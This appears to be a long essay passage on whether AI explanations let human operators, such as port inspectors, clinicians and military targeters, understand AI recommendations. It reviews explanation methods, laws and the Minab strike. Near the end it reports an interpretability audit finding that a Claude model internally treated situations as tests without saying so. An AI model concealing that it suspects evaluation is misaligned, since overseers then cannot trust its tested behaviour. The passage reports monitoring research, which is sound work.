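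A record of final diagnoses might have shown only that two departments rarely followed the AI. Observation also showed that the radiologists found its results hard to interpret, and that colleagues in the same hospital had found a way to use them. Observation alone cannot establish which department's approach led to more accurate diagnoses. Researchers would also need to know what the patients turned out to have, and to account for the departments looking for different conditions.

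### What accidents reveal about operators

Investigators sometimes reconstruct an accident in far more detail than researchers could record on an ordinary day. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The ICRC report states that confusing interfaces contributed to the decisions behind two friendly-fire shootdowns in Iraq, apparently these two, although it dates them to 2004. It also cites confusing interfaces as a factor in the US Navy's shooting down of the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988.

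Such cases show that a misleading display can contribute to a fatal decision by trained people, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how many times crews saw a false alarm and rightly held their fire, and such decisions are rarely investigated. A famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who may have helped prevent a nuclear war by disregarding a warning system that wrongly showed incoming missiles. Neither his decision nor the shootdowns show whether operators can generally spot false alarms.

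Secrecy limits the evidence further. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the ICRC report, nobody had loaded the list of sites the crew must not strike into their guidance system, which contributed to the mistake. The published investigation withheld further information about the system and its limitations, so outsiders cannot judge what the crew should have known about it.

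Even less is public about the strike on a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. Palantir's AI-enabled system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The cause of the strike remains in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know how, if at all, Claude was used in the strike, The Next Web reported in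 *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The death toll and the use of Maven in the war do not show that an operator misunderstood an AI recommendation. The public record does not establish whether Maven recommended the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or whether they knew how old the intelligence was. If the intelligence was out of date, someone who understood the software very well could still have approved the strike, because the error would have been in the software's input.

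The pace of the strikes doesn't settle the question either, though it is suggestive. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. But many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was about such systems in general, so it isn't evidence of what happened at Minab.

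To find out whether the operators understood the system, investigators would need records of what it displayed, the date of the underlying information, and how long each person had to examine the display. They would also need to ask what the operators believed about the system at the time. Answers given after the strike might be unreliable, because people who know how a decision turned out may misremember how sure they were. A prediction test given before the war, using cases with outdated intelligence, would be better evidence.

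## Whether understanding can be measured from the system alone

A prediction test needs operators, time to test them, and cases with known answers. A port authority would save much of this work if engineers could calculate from the system alone how well inspectors will understand its recommendations. A short argument suggests that they can't:

1. Understanding a recommendation means being able to do certain things with it, such as foreseeing it, saying what would change it, and noticing when it is wrong.
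2. Whether somebody can do these things depends on the person and the operating conditions as well as on the system.
3. Engineers calculate a computed score from the system, its data and its explanations, and nothing else.
4. The score therefore stays the same when the person or the conditions change, even if the understanding does not.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. Systems with higher scores might still be easier to understand on average, but a port could not use the score to find out which of its inspectors understand the system, or whether they still do when the queue is long.

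### Testing the premises

Measuring understanding first requires saying what it is, and philosophers disagree about that. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, notes that understanding can mean grasping a correct explanation, grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, or being able to do something. Philosophers who stress practical understanding also disagree about what it is. Bengson holds that it is an intellectual grasp of a method, shown in skilled action. Stuart objects, citing a four-year study of ecologists, that people often master a practice before anyone can spell out its method. Stuart holds instead that practical understanding consists of skills, which people learn through practice and use with some control.

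The argument works on all these accounts, because a grasp, like a skill, belongs to a person. Engineers can check that an explanation is correct without finding out whether an inspector has grasped it. The choice of account matters more for test design. An examiner should ask inspectors for their reasons if understanding is a grasp of a method, but watching what they do with unfamiliar containers could be enough if it is a skill.

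The second step holds better for some systems than for others. Almost any inspector could learn that a system flags every refrigerated container, so a score for that system might come close to measuring everyone's understanding of it. People differ much more in how well they understand complicated systems, as the experiments on expertise found.

Most computed scores fit the third step, but a few include assumptions about people. For example, Rosenfeld's penalty for long explanations starts at about seven rules because of research on human memory. This is a crude assumption, and engineers would have to adjust it for someone who can handle 20 rules or only three.

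A score may not establish how well people understand a system, for three separate reasons. Several accounts can fit the same system, the best explanation depends on the question and who is asking it, and the data don't determine how much understanding is enough.

### Conflicting explanations of one output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one tool to the same output, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One data scientist described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

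The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into measures. Suppose one tool lists weight, shipper and route as the three features that mattered most for container 47, and another lists weight, cargo type and shipper.

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists. Weight and shipper do, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement also requires the feature to have the same position in both lists. Only weight does, so it is 1/3.
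- Sign agreement requires a shared feature to push the output in the same direction in both explanations. If the tools disagree about the direction for the shipper, it is 1/3.

Krishna and colleagues compared six popular tools. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the 11 most important words was below 0.1 for most pairs of tools. The tools agreed more on a model that used seven features of criminal defendants, at least about which five features to list. But any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a fairly high figure there is weak evidence that the tools agree. Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for a simpler model, which suggests that tools may conflict most over the systems people find hardest to understand.

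The results for images depended on whether the features were patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a feature agreement of 0.95. Rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In another study, about 25 researchers and industry practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same output and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to choose.

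Two tools can conflict without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one case. SHAP takes the difference between the output for that case and the average output for a set of comparison cases, and divides it among the features. A feature can account for much of that difference even if small changes to it barely affect the output. If the port's screen shows only one explanation, inspectors will not see the conflict, but they also will not know what the explanation measures.

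*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting developers control. The paper takes no position on the value of the explanations. Two tools might agree about container 47 and still not help the inspector understand the AI's recommendation.

### Systems that share an explanation but behave differently

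Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular explanations can fail to settle the question a user wants to answer. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect.

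Suppose two systems use only a container's weight to estimate the risk that it holds contraband. Container 47 weighs 20 tonnes, and the explanations compare it with a typical container of 10 tonnes.

| Weight | Risk, system A | Risk, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes (comparison) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 18 tonnes | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 20 tonnes (container 47) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 21 tonnes | 0.63 | 0.55 |

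A complete method gives weight a score of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for both systems. An inspector might conclude that a heavier container would look riskier. That is true only of system A, but nothing in the explanation distinguishes the two systems.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the models can be moderately complex, as neural networks can. For any behaviour near a case and any score, somebody could build a model that has both. A user who tries to detect a behaviour from the score alone therefore faces this limit:

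Sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both are worst-case figures over all the models considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also looked at averages. For one very simple family of models, they proved that the sign of a feature's score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

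The port's engineers can still easily find out how a heavier container would change the risk by setting the weight to 21 tonnes and running the system again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying once someone has defined the task. The theorem is therefore a reason to state the question precisely. It does not give a reason to test people, because the engineers can answer this particular question from the system alone.

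Researchers may also make more progress by changing what the explanation describes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attributions fail even for very simple functions when features act together as a correlated group, and it proves a positive result for explanations that score whole groups of features. At the port, such an explanation could score the weight and the declared cargo as a pair, since what matters is whether they match.

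### Looking inside the model

More than one account of a model's inner workings can describe the same behaviour, so an account doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. Suppose a system recommends "inspect" for a container when exactly one of two documents is missing. It might check that at least one is missing and that they aren't both missing, or it might check whether only the first is missing, then whether only the second is. Both procedures give the same recommendation for every container, so engineers would have to find the intermediate steps inside the network to tell them apart.

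The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find those steps by reverse-engineering neural networks. Its results have sometimes conflicted too. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post surveying the field, recounts that teams mapping the concepts inside the same AI reported different results. A feature that seemed to stand for "God" could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

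Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which starts from the working hypothesis that neurons are mostly legible as they are. Many researchers had come to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and must be untangled before anyone can read them. Cammarata suspects that this impression came from poor tools and design problems in early models. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, calls it good and important work but warns that it does not show that interpretability is about to be solved.

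If Cammarata is right, researchers may come to agree on one account of each network, and conflicting explanations would be less of a problem. But an inspector with a queue of lorries would still need a version of that account short enough to use.

### Questions and the people who ask them

"Why did the system flag container 47?" can be several questions. The inspector may want to know why the system recommended "inspect" and not "pass", the importer why it flagged this container and not a rival's identical one, and an engineer why it flagged a container today that it passed last week. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in his 1980 theory of explanation that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question is incomplete until the context supplies the alternatives and the kind of reason that would count as relevant. Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain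 things also found that in everyday life people ask why one thing happened and not another, and expect a few selected causes, not all of them.

Different people also need to understand different things. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that every behavioural measure concerned the right answer, the system's output, or whether the two differ. An inspector mainly wants the right answer. A developer may care most about the system's errors, and an auditor about whether its outputs and errors comply with the law. A port that reports a single "understandability" score has chosen one of these aims, possibly unintentionally.

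Once someone has specified the question, engineers can often calculate the answer, as in the example of the container that gained a tonne. But whether the answer helps a person depends on what that person already knows. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this second claim.

### Why error detection needs prior knowledge

Their proof concerns a person who sees the system's recommendation for one case, along with an explanation that a program derived from the system alone. In outline:

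1. The explanation adds no information about the right answer to what the system already has, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman also argued.
2. The recommendation is already the system's best estimate of the right answer.
3. A person who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than follow the recommendation, with or without the explanation.
4. To catch an error with the explanation's help, the person must bring some knowledge of the task.

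An explanation can help people predict a system even if they don't understand the task. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If a tool highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the system files articles containing that string of symbols under sport. But the alien doesn't know what sport is, so it can't tell when the system has misfiled an article. This could be one reason a better score on a prediction test doesn't always lead to better decisions.

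Suppose an explanation shows that the system flagged a load of cotton for being too heavy. A customs officer who knows that cotton absorbs moisture has a reason to doubt the recommendation. A trainee who doesn't know this has no such reason, even though the explanation and its faithfulness score are the same. Chen and colleagues call the officer's judgement one of mechanism, meaning whether the link between the input and the output makes sense. The officer could also judge relevance, for example if the system had relied on the colour of the container.

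Such judgements can be wrong. One system for spotting fake reviews of Chicago hotels relied on the word "Chicago". The way a review mentioned the city was informative because people who invent reviews tend to give fewer details, such as a street or neighbourhood. Someone who dismissed the word because it looks irrelevant would have rejected a good signal. Chen and colleagues suggest that an explanation like this might teach people something new about the task.

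The theorem covers only explanations that a program derives from the system alone, so it doesn't apply if the port adds facts about past results. For example, the screen could show that the system has been right only 60 per cent of the time when it relied mainly on weight. Even the alien could use that fact if it had a way to read percentages. The theorem also doesn't apply to people who learn from feedback, as the players of the assembly-line game did.

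Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An invented AI system gave its own answer and highlighted one of the two features. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the names of the features with "feature A" and "feature B", so these participants could make little use of what they knew about the world. They agreed with the system 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names.

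Among the participants who saw the names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that both tend to raise income. They agreed with the system 91 per cent of the time when its answer and explanation both fitted these beliefs. Agreement fell to 84 per cent when the answer was the same but the explanation highlighted age, in effect crediting a young person's high income to their youth. The experiment shows that the same explanation can affect people differently depending on what they know, and no score for the explanation alone would include that difference. The researchers invented the system's answers and measured only agreement, so the results do not show that prior knowledge helped people catch real errors.

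### How much understanding is enough

Even perfect data about a system and its operators would not show whether the operators understand it well enough. Suppose that opening a container costs the port one unit of time and money, and letting contraband through costs R units. Opening a container is then worthwhile when the chance that it holds contraband is more than 1/R.

Suppose an inspector can tell that a container marked "pass" has less than a 10 per cent chance of holding contraband, but can't be more precise. If R is 5, the inspector should open containers with a chance above 20 per cent, and so knows to leave this one shut. If R is 50, the threshold is 2 per cent, and the inspector doesn't know enough to decide. The system and the inspector are the same in both cases, and only how serious a mistake is has changed.

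Somebody has to choose R, and the choice may differ between a port that mostly intercepts untaxed cigarettes and one that looks for explosives. Hoffman and colleagues made the general point that metrics come from policy. This problem affects tests on people as much as computed scores, so it is no reason to prefer either.

### Readability scores and driving tests

Readability may seem to be a counterexample to this argument. How easy a text is to read depends on the reader, yet publishers measure readability from the text alone. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, converts the average length of a text's sentences and words into a school grade level.

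But the formula works only because its developers first tested US Navy personnel on passages in the 1970s and worked out which lengths went with which level of comprehension. It also misses problems that a reader would notice at once. Shuffling the words within every sentence turns the text into gibberish but doesn't change its grade. A computed score for understandability could work similarly if researchers first established how it relates to what operators can do.

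Driving skill depends on the driver, the car and the road, and examiners measure it by watching the person drive rather than by inspecting the car. Stuart says that people can measure the quality of a skill, at least roughly, by how well it holds up when the environment changes and how often it leads to success. A port could apply the same standard by testing inspectors on both familiar and unfamiliar cargo.

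The driving test therefore shows that understanding is not too personal to measure, but it doesn't support the idea that understanding can be measured from the system alone.

### Standard inspectors and simulated ones

A more practical objection is that the port could hold the person and the conditions fixed. Regulators might define a reference group, such as inspectors with two years' service, and give them 30 seconds for each of 100 archived containers. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the driving cycle used to rate fuel economy, and buyers can still use those ratings to compare cars. A system's result would then be a fair measure of how well that group understands it under those conditions.

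This answers much of the worry about quantifying a person's capacity for understanding, because regulators can define the standard inspector by convention, without a general theory. However, they would have to test people on every new system unless a computed score proved to be a reliable substitute. To check that, they could test the reference group on perhaps 30 systems and see whether inspectors were better at predicting and correcting the systems with higher scores.

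Even a good substitute would give only the group's average, which can hide large differences between people, as it did in Baer and colleagues' experiment. The substitute might also stop working once developers trained their systems to score well on it, just as a writer can improve a readability grade by splitting sentences without making the text clearer. It might also be less reliable in use, because smugglers would not keep to the reference conditions.

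Models of users could become good enough to replace the reference group. Car makers use crash-test dummies, which engineers built from data about human bodies, to learn how a new design protects people without waiting for real accidents. The automated simulators tested so far seemed to solve the task themselves instead of predicting what the system would do, but better ones may avoid this. A port with a simulator that reproduced its inspectors' mistakes could try 50 versions of an explanation in an afternoon, then test the best two on people.

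If that happens, engineers will calculate the most useful scores from the system and a model of its users, so the third step of the argument will no longer describe those scores. The port will still need data from real inspectors to build the model. It will also need more data whenever it changes its recruitment, its training or the work, because a model built from earlier data can be a poor guide after such a change.

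### Partial tools for understanding models

Some developers have stopped prioritising a complete explanation of how their models work. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

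One reason is that investigators increasingly need to know what was happening inside a model when it misbehaved. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already uses these tools to monitor models that customers use, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, when it gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems.

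*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model under study into a passage of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

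These results are evidence that technical work can improve people's understanding, since auditors learned something true and useful about a model that nobody can fully explain. They also show why a computed score needs checking. The training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward text that is faithful or easy to interpret, so a good reconstruction score alone would not show that a passage is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separately measured how informative the text was and confirmed the audit findings with other methods.

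The users in this case were specialists with time to check what they read. A port inspector who sees the sentence "the system is treating this shipper as familiar" might take it as reassurance or as a warning. The port would have to show the sentence to inspectors and watch what they do to find out which.

### Whether outcomes are enough

The most radical objection is that nobody needs to measure understanding. If the port catches more contraband and searches fewer harmless containers with the system than without it, the authority may not care whether its inspectors understand the system.

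Outcomes are the reason for having the system, but they depend on the people who receive its advice, so this objection offers no way to evaluate the system alone. Engineers can calculate results from the system alone only for an inspector who always follows the recommendation.

Chen and colleagues point out that people may make better decisions with an AI because they have learned when to trust it, or simply because its recommendations gave them better answers. Data on final decisions can't distinguish these explanations without further assumptions. For example, the port's two inspectors had equally good results until the cargo changed.

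The objection is strongest where conditions are stable and mistakes are discovered quickly. A warehouse that uses AI to predict how many boxes to order learns within days whether the advice was good, and can probably manage without studying its staff's mental models. The port gets no such feedback on most of the containers it lets through.

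## What laws require, and training and limits on use as remedies

Several governments already require people to understand the AI systems they use, although there is no agreed way to measure that understanding. The table compares three official rules and one proposal, the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. The rules are the European Union's AI Act, the test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide which clinical software to regulate as a medical device, and the January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons.

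| | Who must understand | What they must understand | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organisation using a high-risk system, and the people overseeing it | The system's abilities, limits and output | The system's design, its instructions and its oversight measures |
| FDA test | Clinicians | The basis of a recommendation | The software's purpose and the information that comes with it |
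| US directive | Trained operators | The interface, and what the weapon can and cannot do | Realistic testing, and training |
| ICRC position | Not specified | The weapon's effects | Not specified |

### The EU's AI Act

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Suppliers must also provide instructions that state the system's accuracy, how they measured it, and any known circumstances that could affect it.

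Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop it. A supplier could do all this without checking whether any overseer understood the system. A separate article requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify how much competence is necessary. This leaves open the question in the title of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

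The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

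The same regulation weakened a broader duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four criteria for exemption. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

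Software that fails the test becomes subject to FDA oversight, but it is not illegal. In effect, a clinician's review can replace the regulator's, but only for some kinds of software, because another criterion excludes anything that analyses medical images. A program that looks for shadows on a scan is therefore a device, no matter how well a radiologist can check it.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information could help a careful clinician, but providing it does not show that clinicians can use it to spot a bad recommendation.

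The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The agency has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. One example in the guidance is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight and blood pressure. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it, but would regulate a version that predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, even though the clinician and the data could be the same.

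### Weapons

The US directive requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", so an interface can comply even if an untrained person could not understand it. The directive also calls for training that teaches operators what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time. These proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so they would not cover a system that only advises an officer.

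In 2023, the states in the UN talks asked their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026.

### Whether any standard sets a number

None of the four sets a numerical threshold for understanding. The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of two people who must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

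A threshold could still come from technical standards, which suppliers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on testing for automation bias, reaction times, overload and training material. DIN listed the draft as open for public comment until 7 October 2026, so it could change. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers practical advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

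A regulator could, for example, require the port's inspectors to catch at least 16 of 20 wrong recommendations mixed in with right ones. An inspector who catches 90 per cent of errors in the long run would pass about 96 per cent of the time, and one who catches 60 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time. An inspector who catches exactly 80 per cent would fail more than a third of the time, so the port might allow a second attempt with new cases. The port would also need to cap the number of right recommendations an inspector could reject, because otherwise inspectors could pass by rejecting everything. The regulator would still have to decide whether 80 per cent is good enough.

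### Training on the actual system

Regulators can also require changes to how people prepare for and use a system. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers should train with the particular system they will use. Explanations that fit on a screen during combat leave out many subtle factors behind a decision, and only someone who knows the system well can tell which explanations to doubt. Wood fears that armed forces with explainable systems will decide that one general training course is enough for all their systems.

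The assembly-line experiments give this some support, because what players learned about the AI's errors applied to only one version of it. But neither those experiments nor the study of West Point cadets compared training on the actual system with a general course.

A certificate can also become outdated even if the system has not changed. In the monograph *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) warns, drawing on work by John Zerilli and co-authors, that relying on AI can erode people's skills. The port could have inspectors judge one container in ten before seeing the recommendation. This would keep them in practice and show how often they are right without the system, which the port needs to know to calculate switching and holding rates.

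### Limits on tasks, places and duration

Restricting where people use a system can make its behaviour easier to predict without changing the system. Wood gives the example of AI pilots for dogfights between fighter jets. The AI pilots' decisions are almost certainly partly opaque, but Wood considers targeting mistakes much less likely there than in other kinds of combat. Missile defence systems identify threats mainly by speed and heading, which operators can understand without an explanation of each decision.

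Suppose half the containers at the port now carry a new type of cargo. The system is right about 90 per cent of the familiar containers and 30 per cent of the new ones, so an inspector who always follows it gets 60 out of 100 right. If the port bans the system for new cargo and the inspector judges those containers without it at 80 per cent accuracy, the total rises to 85. If staff recognise only half of the new containers as new, the total rises only to 72.5, so the benefit of the ban depends on how well staff recognise new cargo.

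Barring the system from unfamiliar cases also helps only if people do better than the system on those cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, giving people all the unfamiliar cases, rather than using the AI alone, would have raised accuracy by about one percentage point in one task and lowered it by about two and eight points in the others. Before a port bans the system for new cargo, it should check how well its inspectors judge that cargo without help.

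Limits on how long a system may operate reduce the chance that conditions will change after someone approves its use. For a weapon, such a change could be civilians arriving in the area. If the chance of an important change is 1 per cent in any hour, the chance over three days is just over half. A commander who can foresee a weapon's effects for the next hour may have little idea of its effects by the end of the week.

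### Time and a second source

Operators need time to question each recommendation, and faster systems can leave them less time by producing more recommendations. Scott Sullivan's *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) discusses Habsora, an AI system that the Israeli military uses to identify targets. Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of targets found in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. If each target received an hour of review, 100 a day would require 13 people working eight-hour shifts. A rule that guarantees time for deliberation would therefore require either enough staff or a limit on how many recommendations the system makes.

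The experimental evidence that more time helps operators is weak. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment could not separate the effect of time pressure from that of a poorer view of the aircraft. The research that Schemmer and colleagues cite supports asking operators for a first decision, which takes time, but it does not show that extra time alone would help.

Extra time is most useful when operators can check a recommendation against other information, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County could. Their resistance to faulty risk scores is probably the best evidence from real work for any of these remedies, although the study did not compare staff who had correct records with staff who did not.

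A second person can also check the system's recommendations, as in the EU's rule on biometric identification. If two inspectors each miss one in four of the system's errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 16. But if both rely on the same forged manifest, they will tend to miss the same errors. The port would gain more by giving the second inspector a different source of information, such as an X-ray image or a call to the port of origin.

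### Monitoring after deployment

The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The European Union dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring plans, to give suppliers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Monitoring only the system, such as through the port's weekly check of 30 random containers, could reveal that its accuracy has dropped but not that inspectors had stopped reading the manifests. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. The port could show inspectors an old container's manifest with a recommendation known to be wrong, and reveal the test before anyone acted on it. One such case every working day would give each inspector 20 in about a month, enough to repeat the certification test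 continuously.

Such tests measure people under their normal working conditions. But inspectors who know about the tests may watch for test cases, and the cases can include only known errors. The random searches would still be needed to find new kinds of error.

### The dispute over what operators need

Sullivan argues that armed forces should give priority to explainable AI because the laws of war require judgements that a commander cannot make about an unexplained output. Commanders must honestly assess, from the facts available, whether a person is a lawful target. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. Sullivan objects that policy is giving explainability less priority. NATO's first AI strategy made it a core principle, but the revised strategy set no goals for achieving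 it, and a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI does not mention it.

These duties don't all require the same kind of explanation. To check a target, a commander needs the underlying evidence, such as the images and their dates, and can compare it with another source without knowing how a neural network processed it. An AI's weighing of civilian harm against military advantage is harder to check, because the commander has to assess the judgement itself. One solution is to limit the AI to estimating parts of that judgement, such as how many civilians are nearby, and leave the weighing to people. Sullivan also describes neural networks as so unlike human thought that tracing their calculations would make no sense to people. If so, demanding full explanations of such networks would not solve the problem, and armed forces would have to use simpler models or keep opaque ones out of some decisions.

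Wood thinks explanations are useful mainly to the engineers who design systems and investigate faults. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. A list of explanations prepared in advance would be either too long to use or incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything the weapon will encounter. With supervised systems, the danger is that an explanation can look convincing but reveal nothing. Wood cites an image classifier that produced almost the same heatmap to explain why a picture showed a Siberian husky and why it showed a transverse flute.

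Wood proposes that soldiers learn to predict a system the way a handler learns to predict a dog. Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and each calls for a different response. Describing them to a stranger would help little, because "faster and more frantic" means nothing to someone who does not know how Buddy usually sniffs.

Popowski and colleagues' finding that people can learn to predict some complex algorithms from examples supports part of this argument. But participants practised only briefly, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could predict a system after months of using it. Experience with an AI system can also become outdated faster than experience with a dog, because a supplier can change the system's behaviour overnight. And a handler learns little from experience about failures too rare to have happened yet.

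In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should judge the whole arrangement of people, AI, data and procedures by how well it suits its environment. A person can check whether an AI system has correctly identified a tank. Nobody can check a prediction of the enemy's intentions in the same way, and even the outcome may not settle whether a plan was good, since the best available plan can fail. Pfaff proposes three kinds of fit:

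- Representational fit is how accurately and clearly the arrangement presents relevant information, without excessive cost or effort.
- Inferential fit is how far the people and the AI together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
- Adaptive fit is how well the arrangement supports timely decisions and improves through feedback.

Commanders would assess all three repeatedly and look for signs of drift. At the port, this would mean checking whether inspectors notice the broken seals, whether they and the system reach sensible conclusions about suspicious cargo, and whether staff learn from the containers they open. This approach includes the operator and the environment, which computed scores leave out. But a single judgement of fit could hide the source of a problem, so the port would still need to test the system and the inspectors separately to find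 it.

*Fighting with Data* agrees with Wood that commanders do not need complete explanations. They already use tools they do not fully understand, because others have calibrated the tools and people routinely question the results. Pfaff also adopts the idea of "cognitive resonance", which Putnoki and Orosz define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. This would be a risky target for designers, because a system that always told the decision-maker what they expected would score close to 1 and never correct their mistakes.

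Pfaff also repeats a warning from Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Whether a more reliable system leads to more missed errors depends on how quickly attention falls as reliability rises. If a system makes ten errors in 100 containers and the inspector catches eight, two get through. If a better system makes four errors but a less attentive inspector catches only one, three get through. If a system makes only one error, at most one gets through, even if the inspector catches nothing.

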